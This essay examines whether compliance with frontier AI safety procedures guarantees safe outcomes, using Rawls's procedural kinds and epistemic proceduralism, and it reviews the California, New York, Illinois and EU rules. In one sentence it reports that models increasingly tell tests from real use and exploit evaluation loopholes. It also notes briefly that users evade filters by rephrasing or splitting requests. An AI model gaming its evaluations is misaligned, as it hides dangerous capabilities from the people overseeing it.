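# Whether compliance with prescribed AI safety procedures guarantees safe outcomes

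## What it means to comply with a safety procedure

A safety procedure for artificial intelligence is a set of steps that a law, an industry code or a company's own policy requires of a developer. Typical steps are writing down how the company will handle severe risks, testing a model before release, adding safeguards and reporting incidents afterwards. If a developer releases a powerful new model and takes every required step on time and exactly as written, the public can infer that certain documents exist, that certain tests took place and that the right people signed off. How far compliance also supports the belief that the model is safe depends on what the steps were and how strong a guarantee one has in mind.

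### The basic terms

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems. This includes a model that writes software, answers chemistry questions and drafts contracts about as well as any rival, but not a program that only detects skin cancer, however good it is. Because the definition is relative, a model stops qualifying once better ones appear, even though any dangers it posed remain.

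Developers of frontier AI usually set out their procedures in a safety framework, a written policy on how the company will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks as typically a series of if-then commitments. Under one such commitment, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time.

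To find out whether the "if" part holds, the company runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. One kind compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only the internet. When the results are worrying, the company adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses. Some risk remains because users can sometimes get a harmful answer past the filter by rephrasing the request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. The risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place is called the residual risk.

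Compliance is doing what a rule or framework prescribes, as written. Adequacy is whether the procedure, if followed, would keep risk at an acceptable level. If a framework prescribes a test of 200 biology questions and treats any score under 60% as reassuring, a company complies by asking all 200 questions, recording its model's score of 45%, and filing the result. Whether those questions would expose a model that could help someone build a weapon is a question of adequacy, which can't be settled by checking that the company asked them.

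*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) bases its proposal for outside reviewers on the distinction between whether a company follows its safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) also puts "adequacy" and "adherence" under separate headings. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate compliance review could create a false sense of security. I think an accurate one could too, if readers take "the company followed its framework" to mean "the framework was good enough".

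Compliance also depends on which document a company follows, and the documents differ. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta's framework rules out releasing a model that Meta rates as high-risk. NVIDIA's requires a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval for a model with the second-highest risk score. In principle, two companies could assess very similar models and both truthfully report full compliance, even if only one of them released its model.

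### Three kinds of rule

How much compliance reveals depends first on what the rule specifies. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output. Prescriptive rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", apply at the acting stage and specify the means. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and usually keep records. Performance standards apply at the output stage and specify the result, but let the firm choose how to achieve it.

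In food safety, a prescriptive rule might set the time and temperature at which a plant must cook its sausages, while a performance standard might cap the bacteria in the finished sausage. The hazard-analysis rules that US regulators introduced for meat and poultry in 1996 are management-based. Each plant must find the points in its production line where it can control contamination, set and monitor a limit for each, and correct any breach. The regulators offer examples of hazards and responses, but the plant chooses the limits. Its plan does not need advance approval, though inspectors can later find it deficient.

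The same division carries over to frontier AI, with invented examples in the second column:

| Kind of rule | Example for frontier AI | What compliance establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Train the model on human ratings of its answers | The developer used the required method |
| Management-based | Identify severe risks, write a safety framework and follow it | The developer made a plan and carried it out |
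| Performance standard | The model must give usable instructions for a nerve agent in fewer than one in a million attempts | The model achieves the result, if someone can measure it |

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. In *Wood v. General Motors Corp.* (1988), quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, the court observed that requiring a vehicle to have lights is not very different from requiring that its driver be able to see in the dark. That is true on a clear night, but in thick fog a car with working lights still meets the first requirement, even though its driver may see almost nothing.

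Under a performance standard, complying means achieving the required result, so someone has to state the right result and measure it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that a regulator can reasonably hold an AI-assisted braking system to the test that any other brakes must pass. A general-purpose model has no comparable function to test, because people use it for too many things, and the outputs of concern can be too numerous or too hard to define. Coglianese and Crum conclude that management-based regulation suits AI better and is often the only practical option.

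If they are right, compliance in this field will mostly mean that a developer made a plan and followed it. Safety would then depend mostly on the quality of the plan, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the meaning of "good management" is ambiguous. A perfunctory risk analysis with something under every required heading may well meet the requirements as written.

### How strong a guarantee?

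The word "guarantee" can cover at least three different claims, and it is easy to defend a weak one while appearing to defend a strong one. Let "safe" mean that a released model causes no severe harm of the kind the rules address, let "harm" mean that it does cause such harm, and read P(A | B) as the probability of A given B. The claims are then:

- Certainty: P(safe | complied) = 1. If the developer complied, the model will not cause severe harm.
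- Bounded risk: P(harm | complied) ≤ ε, where ε is a stated limit, such as one in a thousand.
- Better odds: P(safe | complied) > P(safe | not complied). Models from developers that comply are more likely to be safe than models from developers that do not.

People ordinarily use "guarantee" to mean certainty, which corresponds to what the philosopher John Rawls called a perfect procedure. A single developer that complied and still released a model that caused severe harm would be enough to refute the claim that compliance guarantees safety in this sense.

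Bounded risk is a more modest claim, and aviation and nuclear power regulators use numerical limits of this kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, safety frameworks for frontier AI typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Without such a threshold, ε has no value, and nobody can verify that a procedure keeps risk below it.

Even with a set limit on risk, it would take a long track record to show that releases stay within it. If 30 compliant releases caused no severe harm, and the releases were independent and equally risky, the chance of severe harm per release could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 3,000 releases without severe harm to show that the chance is below one in a thousand. Frontier models also change between releases, so the assumption of equal risk is doubtful. Evidence that releases meet a tight limit would have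 to come largely from sources other than their track record.

The best-supported claim about compliance is that it makes safe outcomes more likely, at least in industries other than AI. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in US states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after hazard-analysis rules took effect. They add that such results are "never guaranteed". These findings are averages across many firms, so a particular firm could still follow the rules and cause harm.

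The inequality is also a weak condition. It holds even if compliance raises the probability of safety only from 60% to 61%. It can hold even if the procedure has no effect, because careful developers may be more likely both to comply and to build safe models. Showing that the procedure itself helps would require comparing developers that are otherwise alike.

A bound on the risk of harm after compliance also does not imply that compliance reduces that risk. If nearly every model were harmless to begin with, the chance of harm would be tiny with or without compliance.

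### From the rule to the result

For compliance to produce safety, a series of things must go right between the text of the rule and the world in which people use the model. There are five links:

1. The rule fits its purpose. Following it, under the conditions it presupposes, would keep risk acceptable.
2. The developer carries the rule out. It runs the tests, installs the safeguards and keeps the records.
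3. The evidence is true. What the tests indicate about the model matches what the model can and will do.
4. The release decision follows the evidence. Bad results stop or delay the release, or lead to safeguards that deal with the problem.
5. Conditions after release match those the developer assumed. Users, safeguards and connected software behave roughly as they did in the risk analysis.

In the weapons example, the first link fails if the framework covers biology well but the model's real danger lies elsewhere, because the developer can then comply with the framework without addressing that danger. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare do not all cover the same risks. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, for instance, while OpenAI's lists only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

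The third link fails when an evaluation passes a dangerous model as safe (a false negative). Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In such a case, the company has run the test properly and recorded the score honestly, but the score is wrong.

The fourth link depends heavily on whether the rule ties the decision to release a model to the result of the risk assessment. Some rules only require a company to assess a risk and report it, so the company can read an alarming report, release the model anyway and still comply. Under rules that tie release to the result, ignoring a bad result is a breach.

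The fifth link can fail months after release, even if no one made a mistake beforehand. A user may find a phrasing that the filter misses, or an outside programmer may connect the model to tools that let it do things it could not do in the tests. If the company has published the model's weights (the numerical values that determine its behaviour), it can no longer count on users to keep its safeguards in place.

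The second link is different because it fails when a developer breaks the rules. A developer that skips a test, falsifies a result or switches off a filter it promised to maintain has not complied, so any harm that follows is little evidence of what compliance would have achieved. Rule-breaking is still a serious problem. Bengio and colleagues note that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found companies had kept them unevenly. The remedies for rule-breaking are inspection, whistleblowing and penalties, but these make developers follow a rule more faithfully without correcting the rule if it is inadequate.

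So when a developer has complied, the second link holds by definition, and the fourth may hold too if the rule binds the release decision. The others remain open. Simple arithmetic indicates how much that matters. Let *r* be the highest chance of harm when every link holds, which is the residual risk the procedure knowingly accepts. Let *p*₁, *p*₃, *p*₄ and *p*₅ be the chances that the first, third, fourth and fifth links fail, given that the developer complied. Then:

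P(harm | complied) ≤ *r* + *p*₁ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅

Harm occurs either with every link intact, which has a probability of at most *r*, or with at least one link broken. The probability that at least one link breaks is no greater than the sum of the links' separate probabilities of breaking, whether or not the breaks are independent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the accepted residual risk is one in 10,000 and that each of the four links has a 1% chance of failing. The ceiling on the chance of harm is then 4.01%, about 400 times the accepted residual risk. Better safeguards that cut *r* to zero would lower the ceiling only to 4%. The true figure could be far below the ceiling, since a failed link often does no harm, as when a test gives a false result about a harmless model. But a developer using this calculation to support a limit of one in a thousand would need to show that each link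 fails, on average, less than about once in 4,400 cases.

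## Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

A developer that promises safe results based on its procedures needs every step from the rule to the result to work almost without exception. Some procedures outside AI are that reliable, and others make their results right by definition. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) classified procedures while asking when a fair way of dividing things is enough to make the shares fair. His kinds differ in whether there is a test of the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure and, if there is, whether anyone can devise a procedure that is sure to produce that result.

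### A cake, a trial and a bet

Sharing a cake can illustrate what Rawls calls perfect procedural justice. Several people agree that equal slices would be fair. One of them cuts the cake, the others choose first, and the cutter takes the last slice. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible will make the slices equal, because any larger slice will go to someone else. Anyone can check the result by weighing the slices, without knowing who cut them.

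Rawls also mentions, and sets aside, the assumptions that the cutter can cut equally and wants a large slice. If the cutter has a shaky hand or wants only a small slice, everyone can follow the rule and still get unequal slices. So even this model of a guaranteed outcome depends on conditions that the rule does not ensure. Rawls thought that perfect procedures were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

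A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has a separate test of the right result, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the crime, but no set of legal rules always produces that result. Suppose an honest witness identifies a man who closely resembles the real burglar but was at home alone that night. The lawyers, the judge and the jury may all do their work properly and still send an innocent man to prison. Rawls says that such a miscarriage of justice comes from "no human fault" but from an unlucky combination of circumstances that defeats the purpose of the rules.

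Gambling is different because there is no separate test of whether the outcome is fair. If some friends make a series of fair bets and one of them ends up with all the money, nobody can tell from the distribution alone whether it is the right one. It is fair, or at least not unfair, because it came about through fair bets, and any other distribution would have been equally fair if the bets had gone that way. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, and he requires that each bet has an expected gain of zero, the players join voluntarily and no one cheats. The bets must also actually take place, because a distribution isn't made fair by the fact that fair bets could have produced it.

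Later in the book, Rawls adds a mixed case, which he calls quasi-pure procedural justice. On many questions of social and economic policy, his principles of justice rule out some laws without choosing among the rest. A law is then just if it lies within the allowed range and a properly authorised legislature has enacted it. Speed limits work similarly. On a residential street, 20 or 30 miles per hour may both be reasonable, and if the council picks 30, then 30 is the right limit. A limit of 90 would be wrong even if the council had voted for it properly.

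| Kind of procedure | Is there a separate test of the right result? | Is the procedure sure to reach it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts the cake and takes the last slice |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | The question does not arise | A series of fair bets |
| Quasi-pure | Only for the edges of an allowed range | The question does not arise within the range | A legislature chooses among acceptable policies |

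### Why safety rules are imperfect procedures

Researchers have already used these terms in work on AI, but mostly to discuss fairness. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses all three main categories and takes pure procedural justice as its model for automated decisions about people. Applying the categories to rules against severe harm appears to be new, so the case for doing so must rest on how well they fit.

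AI safety procedures resemble perfect and imperfect procedures in that their outcomes can be judged by a separate test. If a model helps someone spread a dangerous virus and a thousand people die, the outcome is bad even if the developer filed its risk assessment on time. Following a safety procedure can change the outcome, as when a filter required by the developer's framework stops the attacker, but the filter prevents deaths causally, as a seat belt does. A fair bet is a pure procedure, so its result is right because the procedure was followed, and there is no separate test.

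People who argue about safety rules also assume a standard of safety separate from the rules. Critics of an evaluation complain that it would miss dangerous models, which makes sense only if a model can pass and still be dangerous. Rawls similarly says that the problem of designing a constitution is not well posed without an independent standard for the laws it should produce.

No one has a procedure that is sure to reach the right result for a general-purpose model. Developers can test only a tiny share of the requests that users will make, and they can't control what users do with the answers. Mathematical proof is the most serious attempt to turn an imperfect safety procedure into a perfect one. The procedures that laws and frameworks now prescribe resemble the political procedures Rawls describes. He argues that no scheme of rules guarantees that a legislature will never pass an unjust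 law, so the best anyone can do is choose the fair and feasible scheme most likely to produce just laws.

A trial is an easier case in one respect, because the defendant's guilt or innocence is settled before it begins. The harm a model will do has not yet happened, and it depends partly on people the developer has never met. Someone deciding whether to release a model is therefore more like a parole board, which has to predict whether a prisoner will offend again. Having to predict makes mistakes more likely, but it does not make the procedure pure, because the prisoner will either offend or not, whatever the board decides and however carefully it deliberates.

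"Imperfect" is also a broad label. It covers both a jury trial and a medieval trial by ordeal, since neither is sure to identify the guilty. A developer that complies and still causes harm may therefore have followed the best procedure available and been unlucky, or followed a poor procedure when a better one was available. Only the first case resembles Rawls's example of an honest court that reaches the wrong verdict through no human fault. In the second, someone chose the poor procedure, and the fact that no procedure is perfect is a bad excuse for that choice.

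### Wrongly blocked and wrongly released

A trial can go wrong by convicting the innocent or by acquitting the guilty. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (Cangiotti and Loi, 2022) describes any trial procedure by two probabilities: that it convicts a guilty defendant and that it convicts an innocent one. The paper assumes that a defendant can be innocent even if no feasible procedure would establish it, so the standard for a correct verdict is independent of the procedure.

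The translation to AI is straightforward. Call a model dangerous if releasing it would lead to severe harm, and let the possible decisions be to block it or to release it. Then:

- *h* = P(blocked | dangerous), so 1 − *h* is the rate of wrongful release.
- *k* = P(blocked | not dangerous), which is the rate of wrongful blocking.

A perfect procedure has *h* = 1 and *k* = 0. Cangiotti and Loi give an invented example with 2,500 guilty and 7,500 innocent defendants, in which the courts convict three quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent. The courts therefore imprison 1,875 guilty and 750 innocent people and let 625 guilty people go free. If the defendants were AI models, developers would release 7,375 of them, and about one in twelve of those would be dangerous.

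That last figure depends on how common dangerous models are to begin with. If *d* is the share of all models that are dangerous, then:

P(dangerous | released) = (1 − *h*)*d* / [(1 − *h*)*d* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *d*)]

When *d* is 25%, as in the example, the result is 8.5%. When *d* is 1% and the procedure is the same, the result is 0.28%, or about one in 360. A regulator who looked only at released models might mistake this improvement in the models for an improvement in the procedure.

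Cangiotti and Loi call a procedure "degenerate" if it convicts everyone or acquits everyone. The AI equivalent of convicting everyone is banning every release. A developer that complies with such a ban will never wrongly release a dangerous model, though thieves might still steal the model or the company might misuse it internally. Wrongful release is therefore easy to rule out if blocking harmless models is acceptable. The guarantee becomes hard when the procedure must also meet the other half of the "if and only if" and release the models that are not dangerous. People who believe that every system above a certain level of capability is dangerous will see a ban on those systems as close to a perfect procedure, because they think it blocks no harmless ones. They disagree with other people about *d*, and no analysis of procedures will resolve that disagreement.

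At the other extreme, procedures with *h* = *k* are as likely to block a harmless model as a dangerous one. Examples are a coin toss and a set of tests whose results are unrelated to the danger in question. The formula then reduces to *d*, so dangerous models are as common among released models as among all models. A developer could follow such a procedure faultlessly without anyone learning anything about whether the model is dangerous.

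Most real procedures fall between these extremes. With a given set of tests, a stricter pass mark usually blocks more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error. Criminal courts lean towards acquittal because they regard punishing an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. A regulator has reason to lean towards blocking a model if wrongly releasing it could lead to an epidemic.

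How far to lean depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrongful release costs *L*, a wrongful block costs *B*, and the model has a probability *p* of being dangerous. The expected cost of releasing it is *pL*, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If wrongful release is 999 times as bad as wrongful blocking, the regulator should block any model with more than a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. If it is only nine times as bad, the limit rises to one in ten. Tests of the model may help estimate this chance, *p*, but they can't determine how many delayed medicines or lost jobs are as bad as one death. Someone has to choose those weights, which raises a serious objection to calling safety rules imperfect procedures.

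### Who decides what is safe enough?

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* focuses on a definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. No instrument measures whether a risk is acceptable. Kasperson (1983), in *Acceptability of human risk*, saw little reason to expect people to agree on how much risk to tolerate, and argued that process is a better guide for society than formal analysis. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that acceptability also depends on a technology's benefits, and that nobody should judge it without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to the risk.

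Lawmakers have had to make this choice in practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined how the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, dealt with the acceptability of residual risk. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, negotiators were choosing between two approaches to defining "acceptable" risk, one of which would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" in design and development.

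Safety may partly be a matter of pure procedure. On this view, a model is safe enough if its developer did everything a fair and inclusive body required before release, because meeting those requirements is all that "safe enough" means. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a similar idea about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. On "fair process" views, a system may count as aligned if the process that set its objectives was inclusive, transparent and fair, even if people still disagree about values.

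The objection is correct about the limit. Some limits are indefensible, such as one that accepts a one in two chance of catastrophe in exchange for a slightly better chatbot. But within the defensible range, there may be no fact that makes a limit of one in 10,000 correct and one in 20,000 incorrect, and the proper authority can settle the matter by choosing one. The choice of a limit is therefore a quasi-pure procedure.

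But setting the limit doesn't determine whether a particular model meets it. A car doing 45 miles per hour breaks a limit of 30 even if the council that set the limit declares that the car was doing 28. If the authority sets the limit for AI at one in 10,000, a model with a risk of one in 50 exceeds it, even if the developer has completed every required step and everyone involved sincerely believes that the model is fine. *Relative Principals* reaches a compatible conclusion about alignment, that agreement on procedure does not remove the other sources of misalignment.

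A defender of the pure view could go further and let the authority define an acceptable model as one that passes the prescribed tests. Compliance would then guarantee acceptability, but only because the authority had redefined "acceptable". The council could likewise define "not speeding" as "not recorded above 30 by the camera". If the camera broke, no driver would count as speeding, but pedestrians would be in as much danger as before.

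The speed limit comparison makes things look too easy, however. A good instrument can measure a car's speed, but no instrument can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Two competent experts might put that chance at one in 100 and one in 100,000, with neither able to show that the other is wrong. Where the limit is a phrase like "acceptable risk" instead of a number, and the only evidence is an assessor's judgement, the assessor's verdict in practice largely defines what is safe enough. The objection holds to that extent. It does not hold if "safe" has the plainer meaning that a released model causes no severe harm, because a model can be judged safe and still cause such harm.

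Exposure to AI risk also differs from a fair bet. Rawls's gamblers chose to play, but someone who has never used a chatbot can die in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start. According to Kasperson, most technological risks "are not accepted but are imposed". The gamblers also know their odds. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that clear-cut cases of known probabilities are mostly idealised ones involving dice or coins, and that real-life cases typically involve uncertainty. And since a pure procedure confers fairness only when people actually carry it out, a developer can't defend a risk by arguing that the public would have agreed to it if asked.

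If every person had to consent to a risk, no one could build a road or a power station. A more realistic requirement is that people have a fair say in setting the limit. *Towards a fair procedure for risk management* (Hermansson, 2010) compares two versions: a thought experiment about what people would agree to, based on Rawls's theory of justice, and an actual dialogue that includes those affected, based on the work of Iris Marion Young. Actual dialogue is the better way to set a particular limit, because quasi-pure justice also requires that an authorised body has really made the decision. A company that picks its own limit in private has neither included those affected nor left the decision to an authorised body. A limit that everyone helped to choose would make any resulting harm less unfair, but people would still be harmed.

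### What an imperfect procedure can still justify

Even if procedures matter only as a means to good outcomes, a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot measure the outcomes instead, because they do not exist yet. The decision has to be based on the result of the procedure or on something worse. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) raises the possibility that assessments of AI's impact need only measure outcomes, if all we need to know about a procedure is what outcomes it leads to.

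Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) gives an account of why people should sometimes act on a verdict that may be wrong. By "authority" he means the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands, and by "legitimacy" he means that a state may permissibly issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. He starts by asking why democracies hold elections. If all that mattered were giving everyone an equal chance to influence the result, a coin toss would do just as well and cost far less, since no one can influence it at all. But hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss, so Estlund infers that people also expect an election to do better than chance at finding good answers.

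Estlund's model is the jury. After a proper trial, the jailer has a duty not to release a convicted prisoner, and private citizens have a duty not to punish someone the jury has acquitted. Within limits, these duties hold even when the verdict is wrong, because otherwise everyone would be entitled to retry the case for themselves and act on their own verdict. But the duties also depend on the tendency of evidence, cross-examination and deliberation to separate the guilty from the innocent. If juries reached verdicts at random, Estlund sees little reason why jailers or vigilantes should obey them. He calls this view epistemic proceduralism. It holds that a decision binds people because of the kind of procedure that produced it, and that a central part of what gives the procedure this authority is its tendency to reach correct decisions.

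Applied to AI, this view suggests that if the public procedure for approving models is sound, an official who approves a model after a careful review may have acted permissibly even if the model later causes harm. A citizen who thinks the review reached the wrong answer should appeal or campaign rather than break into the data centre. A developer that did everything required, and had no other warning, deserves less blame than one that skipped the tests, just as an honest juror who convicts an innocent person deserves less blame than one who took a bribe. (How courts assign blame and damages is a separate matter.) Compliance is a weaker excuse for a developer that knew of a danger the procedure didn't cover.

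None of this requires anyone to believe that the model is safe. Estlund says explicitly that a modestly reliable procedure may give well-informed people no especially important reason to think its decision correct, but it does give them a moral reason to go along with the decision. A prisoner's sister who saw him elsewhere on the night of the crime may be obliged not to break him out of prison, but she is not obliged to believe that he is guilty. Similarly, a rival company's engineer may have to respect a regulator's approval despite having excellent grounds to think the regulator made a mistake.

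Authority of this kind depends on more than compliance. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, an overview of the theory, Estlund (2009) argues that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system, and that this depends crucially on the system being reasonably good at reaching correct verdicts. It would not be if jurors made little effort. Jurors can attend every session, vote and sign the verdict without trying very hard, and evaluators can run every prescribed test without much interest in what would expose a dangerous model. If the rules demand only the tests, those evaluators have complied, but on Estlund's view their approval would carry little authority.

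Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, defends the rival view that a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that meets certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness, and that its legitimacy does not depend on any separate standard for good outcomes. This view seems better suited to choosing how much risk to accept, where there may be no uniquely right answer. It is poorly suited to deciding whether a model exceeds the chosen limit. If a fair and thoughtful process regularly approved models that went on to kill people, its fairness would be a weak reason to keep relying on it.

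Procedures matter even when results are good. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient when public agencies use AI, because a state must also govern through rules and reasons. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a hiring system that recommends applicants from each group at the same rate but gives them no way to correct its results. Similarly, if a regulator blocked exactly the right models on a hunch, developers would have no stated reasons to contest and no way to show that the hunch was wrong.

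Both accounts of legitimacy concern public decisions, but many of the procedures in frontier AI are the developers' own. A company that writes the framework, runs the tests and approves the release is more like a defendant who also sits on the jury. It may reach the right answer, and following its own rules may count in its favour if something goes wrong. But outsiders have much less reason to defer to its judgment than to that of a competent, independent body.

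Even where deference to a procedure's result is due, it should be provisional. Courts reopen convictions when new evidence suggests that someone else committed the crime, because a verdict is an attempt to establish a fact. The result of a fair bet stands because there was no correct winner before the bet was settled. Approving a model is like reaching a verdict, so if users discover a month after release that the model will help them make a nerve agent, the signed paperwork is no reason to keep it on the market.

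## What frontier AI laws require and what compliance with them certifies

An approval is meaningful only if someone competent has judged the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires an official to approve a model before release. Each requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The European Union's code of practice goes further, because developers that sign it must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and justify how they decided.

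| Regime | When the main duties apply | Who has the fullest duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | The attorney general, without routine audits |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From 1 January 2028 | The same | A yearly independent auditor and the attorney general |
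| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission's AI Office |

All four regimes pick out models mainly by the computing power that went into training them, which is a crude stand-in for danger.

### California: follow your own framework

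The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the state's central duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

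The section requires the developer to describe its approach to safeguards but sets no minimum for them. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but no assessment result bars a release. A developer could write that its chief executive will read the assessment and then decide, and it would be following its framework even if the chief executive read an alarming assessment and released the model anyway.

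The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes this reading further in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that a company could say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A court might not accept that, since a framework with no thresholds hardly describes how the company sets them. A thin framework with a paragraph under each of the ten headings would be much harder to challenge.

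One rule in the section doesn't depend on what the framework contains. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, so it can't say a model is harmless when its own tests show otherwise. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely relies on a test that seems sound but is wrong has a defence, even if its model is dangerous.

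The California Legislature was fairly open about these limits in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state its intent to create more transparency and add that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

California also has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

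### New York drops its ban on unsafe releases

New York came close to making an unsafe release illegal in itself. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

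Under that rule, a developer could have written an excellent framework, followed every step and still broken the law. In Rawls's terms, the rule supplied a separate test of the right result, because a court could find the risk unreasonable regardless of the paperwork. The test was vague, and courts might often have applied it only after a disaster. But compliance would have depended on the risk the model posed as well as on the developer's conduct.

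The governor and lawmakers dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases during negotiations. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had highlighted that ban as something California's law lacked. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with duties much like California's and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

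New York's law still differs from California's. It requires a developer to describe its practices "in detail", and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make regulations, including further reporting requirements.

The amended law sets one condition for large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must have a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. Whether a developer meets this condition doesn't depend on how dangerous its model is.

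### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois passed the third state law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it went a significant step beyond the other two by requiring an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise repeats most of California's text. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it deviated and how good its internal controls are.

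This makes developers more likely to do what they promised. It does less to show that they promised the right things, because the audit covers compliance with the statute, which leaves the framework's contents largely to the developer. In the earlier example of the 200 biology questions, an auditor who suspects that the questions are too easy to expose a dangerous model has no obvious place to report that.

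The audit could still bear on safety in one respect, because it covers the whole section of the statute, including a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk that matches California's. An auditor who finds an unpublished test result that contradicts the company's public claims would have reason to report a violation. The audit could therefore catch a developer that conceals a danger it knows about, but it would probably miss one that wrongly believes its model is safe.

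### The European Union: acceptable by whose standard?

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. Providers can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signers of the code's safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

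Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the purpose of a framework is to ensure that a model's systemic risks "are acceptable". Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the risks, analyse each one and determine whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and start again from the first step. Under Commitment 4, it must then decide whether to go ahead based on that determination. California's law does not tie the release decision to the evidence in this way.

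But the signatory also specifies what counts as acceptable. Suppose a provider allows a model to increase a novice's chance of making a nerve agent "moderately" but not "greatly". If tests show a moderate increase, the model passes by the provider's own standard. Unlike in California, the provider must justify that standard in its framework and notify the AI Office of the framework, so a regulator can challenge the standard.

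The AI Office has some grounds for doing so. Frameworks must be "state-of-the-art", so a provider would struggle to defend a criterion much laxer than its competitors'. The chapter also directs readers to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A provider therefore can't easily defend a useless test by saying it satisfied the wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers from August 2026 include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them.

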